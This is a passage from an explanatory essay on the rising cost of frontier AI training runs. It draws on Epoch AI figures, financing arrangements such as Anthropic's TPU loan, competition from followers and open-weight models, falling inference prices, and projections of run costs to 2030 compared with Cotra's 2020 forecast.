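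The more important reason is that developers publish too little for anyone to make an estimate. Epoch AI's counts of large models include only announced models whose compute outsiders can estimate. The lack of a known billion-dollar run is therefore weak evidence that no such run has taken place.

The companies' known resources make a billion-dollar run look likely. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the current spending goes to research and development, and final runs take a tenth of that half, about the share at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would at that rate be spending around $2 billion a year on final runs. The assumption of half is a guess, and the money could be spread over several models, but it would be enough for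 a single billion-dollar run.

Enough hardware for a billion-dollar training run also exists. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Its owner, SpaceXAI, now develops Grok. At about $2 per H100-hour, the price used for Grok 4, a run that filled the whole site would cost a billion dollars in two weeks. Newer chips do the same work for less money, so reaching that total would take longer, perhaps a month. The forecast may well have come true on schedule or early, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

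### A trend line with fewer points

As developers disclose less, the growth rate also becomes harder to measure. Epoch AI's table has seven models from 2023, seven from 2024, one from 2025 and none from 2026. It includes no Anthropic models.

The missing models could bias the line in either direction. If the most expensive runs stay secret, smaller ones take their places in the top ten and the line comes out too flat. The table for 2024, for example, includes MegaScale, a model from ByteDance and Peking University that used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. But when the only recent point is one very large model, it can make the line too steep. The table shows costs growing about twelvefold in just over two years after GPT-4, but without Grok 4 the record would still be Llama's $50 million, and costs would seem to have almost stopped growing.

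A chart of the record cost alone can also mislead, because the record can rise only when someone publishes a new estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the highest cost in Epoch AI's database month by month and puts the increase since GPT-4 at roughly tenfold. The latest observation is from July 2026, a year after Grok 4 came out. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold during that year, but the chart is flat at the end, as if spending had paused.

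## What rising costs imply for who builds frontier models and for how long

Cottier and colleagues argue that if training costs keep rising at the measured rate, only a few companies and governments will be able to pay for frontier models. They say a small group of developers could coordinate more easily on how to develop AI responsibly, but the public would have less oversight of what they build. Universities and independent researchers cannot check a developer's claims by training a comparable model if a single run costs a billion dollars.

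The cost of buying the hardware is the larger barrier. In the study's data, it grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% interval 2.1 to 3.0), about as fast as the cost of the training run. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center now costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of this expense by renting nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But the hardware's owner still has to raise the money, and lenders want assurance that the tenant will pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50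 billion for it. The largest loan, $34.5 billion, buys TPU systems that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that loan if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but demanded 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, though that part is also repaid last.

A developer can therefore train a frontier model without tens of billions of dollars of its own, but it needs revenue that grows fast enough to convince lenders, and probably a supplier large enough to act as guarantor. Few companies can do that, so renting shifts the concentration toward suppliers without removing it.

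### How much less followers pay

The concentration argument applies to the first developer to reach a new level of ability. A later developer can skip many of the experiments because the leaders have already shown which approaches work. It can also train its model on answers written by a leading model, a practice called distillation. If another company has released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the later developer can start from that model instead of training one from scratch.

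Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at about four months in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer's computer trail the frontier by a year or less.

It is harder to say how much money followers save. DeepSeek's low cost figure for V3 leaves out experiments, and Z.ai used only a small share of its research computing for final runs, which suggests that at least one follower still experiments a great deal. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much higher estimate of how quickly it gets cheaper to match an existing model. One commenter thought a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of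 reaching a benchmark score was reasonable or slightly high, but considered it an overestimate of progress in algorithms.

Followers also earn much less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers evidently pay a lot for the newest models, or for the products built around them, and a company with a tenth of the income cannot easily pay for its own frontier training run. Followers also depend on the leaders for outputs to learn from. If the leaders stopped pushing ahead, there would be no new outputs, and the next developer to advance would have to pay for the experiments itself.

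High costs thus seem to limit who has a new ability in its first months more than who has it later. That weakens the hope for easier coordination, since an agreement among the leading developers to withhold a dangerous ability might work for only half a year unless it also covered the developers of open models. Outside researchers can examine open-weight models in detail, which reduces the worry about oversight, but they can't examine the most capable models this way.

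### What the falling price of AI shows

Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year, which seems to run counter to rising training costs. For *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

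The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a somewhat lower rate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and add that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

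These are the costs of running an existing model, which can fall 13-fold a year while training costs rise 2.4-fold. They show that anyone content with last year's level of ability can have it for a small fraction of last year's price, which matters a great deal for who can use AI. They don't measure what it cost to train GPT-5.6 Luna, still less what it would have cost a company without OpenAI's earlier models, data and staff, or what the next frontier run will cost.

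The economist Alex Tabarrok reads the finding as good news for the leading companies. In his blog post *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he argues that open models threaten these companies less than it appears, because frontier models are quickly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The move from o3 to Luna fits his argument, since both came from OpenAI. But open models can get cheaper too, and a fall in the lowest available price doesn't show which group is gaining on the other.

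Training budgets may rise as AI models become cheaper to use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than computing costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Revenue from that usage helps pay for larger training runs.

### Money and better chips

How long training runs can keep growing depends mostly on money. A developer can use more training compute by spending more or by getting more computing for each dollar. On Epoch AI's current figures, spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and computing per dollar by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. Multiplied together, these roughly give the total growth in compute, a factor of about 5 a year. Spending accounts for nearly four fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

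If spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as the original study estimated, rather than 3.5, a dollar would have to buy about 2.1 times as much computing each year to account for the rest of the growth in training compute. That is well above the general rate at which chips improve. Even then, spending would account for more than half of the growth.

If spending on final runs stopped growing, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to roughly the rate at which chips improve, 1.45 times a year. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies compute by about 3,100 and the slower rate by about six. A run 100 times the size of today's largest would be less than three years away at the faster rate and more than twelve at the slower one. Many forecasts of advanced AI treat training compute as a main cause of progress, so they depend heavily on assumptions about spending.

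If total spending stopped growing, the full effect would take time to appear. Final training runs use only a small share of research computing, so a company with a flat budget could still make its largest run several times larger by cutting back on other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that flat purchases of chips would also keep adding to the number in use for some years.

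### From Grok 4 to 2030

The latest run to project from is Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million in July 2025. If costs grow 2.4 times a year from there, the largest run will cost about $39 billion after five years, or about $257 billion if they grow 3.5 times a year.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast training costs in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

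| Year | Grok 4's cost growing 2.4 times a year | Grok 4's cost growing 3.5 times a year | Cotra's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.49 billion | $0.49 billion | $1 billion |
| 2026 | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| 2028 | $6.8 billion | $21 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2029 | $16 billion | $74 billion | $4 billion |
| 2030 | $39 billion | $257 billion | $5.7 billion |

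Cotra's forecast for 2025 holds up well. It is twice the Grok 4 estimate, but that estimate could easily be off by more than a factor of two. As of 2020, the most expensive models in Epoch AI's table had cost a few million dollars, so she was predicting that costs would rise a few hundredfold in five years.

Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, or grow 1.4 times a year, which looks too cautious so far. No published estimate tests this directly, but the companies' total spending on computing has shown no sign of slowing to that rate. Her limit of 1% of GDP would be about $330 billion for the United States today. The largest run would reach that limit in the 2040s on her path, around the end of 2032 if costs grew 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's, and during 2030 if they grew 3.5 times a year.

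Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. A single training run in 2030 would cost as much as Anthropic's current annual spending on all its computing and infrastructure, including serving customers, under the lower projection, and about a quarter of what the whole industry now spends in a year on AI chips and data centers under the higher one.

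Those comparisons make the projections look easier to reach than they are, because a final training run accounts for only a small part of a company's computing bill. If that part is a twentieth, as in the earlier rough estimate for Anthropic, a company doing a $39 billion run would spend nearly $800 billion a year on computing, and one doing a $257 billion run would spend more than $5 trillion. Companies could lower those totals by giving final runs a larger share, but it would be hard to reduce the $5 trillion total to an amount a single company could pay.

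### The case for continued growth

Revenue has so far kept up with costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The two companies' combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic alone had reached a rate of about $81 billion a year.

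The companies have also signed contracts for much of the growth to come. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, as amended in November, lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). An earlier amendment excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments from its stated total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

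Anthropic's $451.6 billion in commitments would cover a bill that starts at $40 billion a year and grows by about half each year until 2030. If its spending kept quadrupling each year, it would use up the commitments in about two years. Anthropic can sign more contracts, so the commitments are a minimum for its spending, which makes them good evidence that spending won't collapse but weak evidence that it will keep quadrupling.

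Leading developers can also grow by taking compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

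Lenders do not appear to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI reports that the companies behind Anthropic's TPU loan describe it as the first deal on a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers through 2028. At $38 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion. Investors have committed less than a twentieth of that so far, and such loans have not yet been through a bad year.

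### The case for a slowdown

Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that growing 4 times a year would then require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double each year, even allowing for better chips. That may understate the increase, because chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which implies that spending would have to about triple (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3).

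That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 if it doubled every year, or $27 trillion if it tripled every year. The higher figure is close to the present size of the American economy. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth.

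The supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the leading developers' demand for it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, grows about 70% a year, and Axios expected it to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI calculated in June that by the third quarter, five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course to have capital spending that exceeds the cash their businesses bring in, so they will increasingly have to fund further growth in spending from borrowing or reserves.

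There are signs of strain at Anthropic too. Its computing bill rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). About half of the bill was for short-term computing, which costs considerably more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. The company returned to an operating loss, and its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Growth of 47% a quarter, if sustained, would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

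Part of the fourfold growth in spending paid for the same computing at higher prices on short-term contracts, because GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. While supply stays tight, a developer that rents does not get the full benefit of better chips, and its compute may grow more slowly than the usual split of growth between spending and hardware improvements implies.

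Revenue growth would reach a similar limit a little later. According to You and Bye, revenue at the two companies would match the size of today's world economy in about six years if it kept tripling, though they don't offer this as a forecast. Within that time, either the growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy that pays for it.

The arguments on the two sides mostly concern different years. Contracts, lenders and computing capacity that others still use can sustain the leading developers' fast growth for the next two or three years, but limits on capital spending begin to constrain them toward the end of the decade. A $39 billion run in 2030 would not require a transformation of the economy, especially if developers gave their final runs a larger share of their chips, but a $257 billion run probably would.
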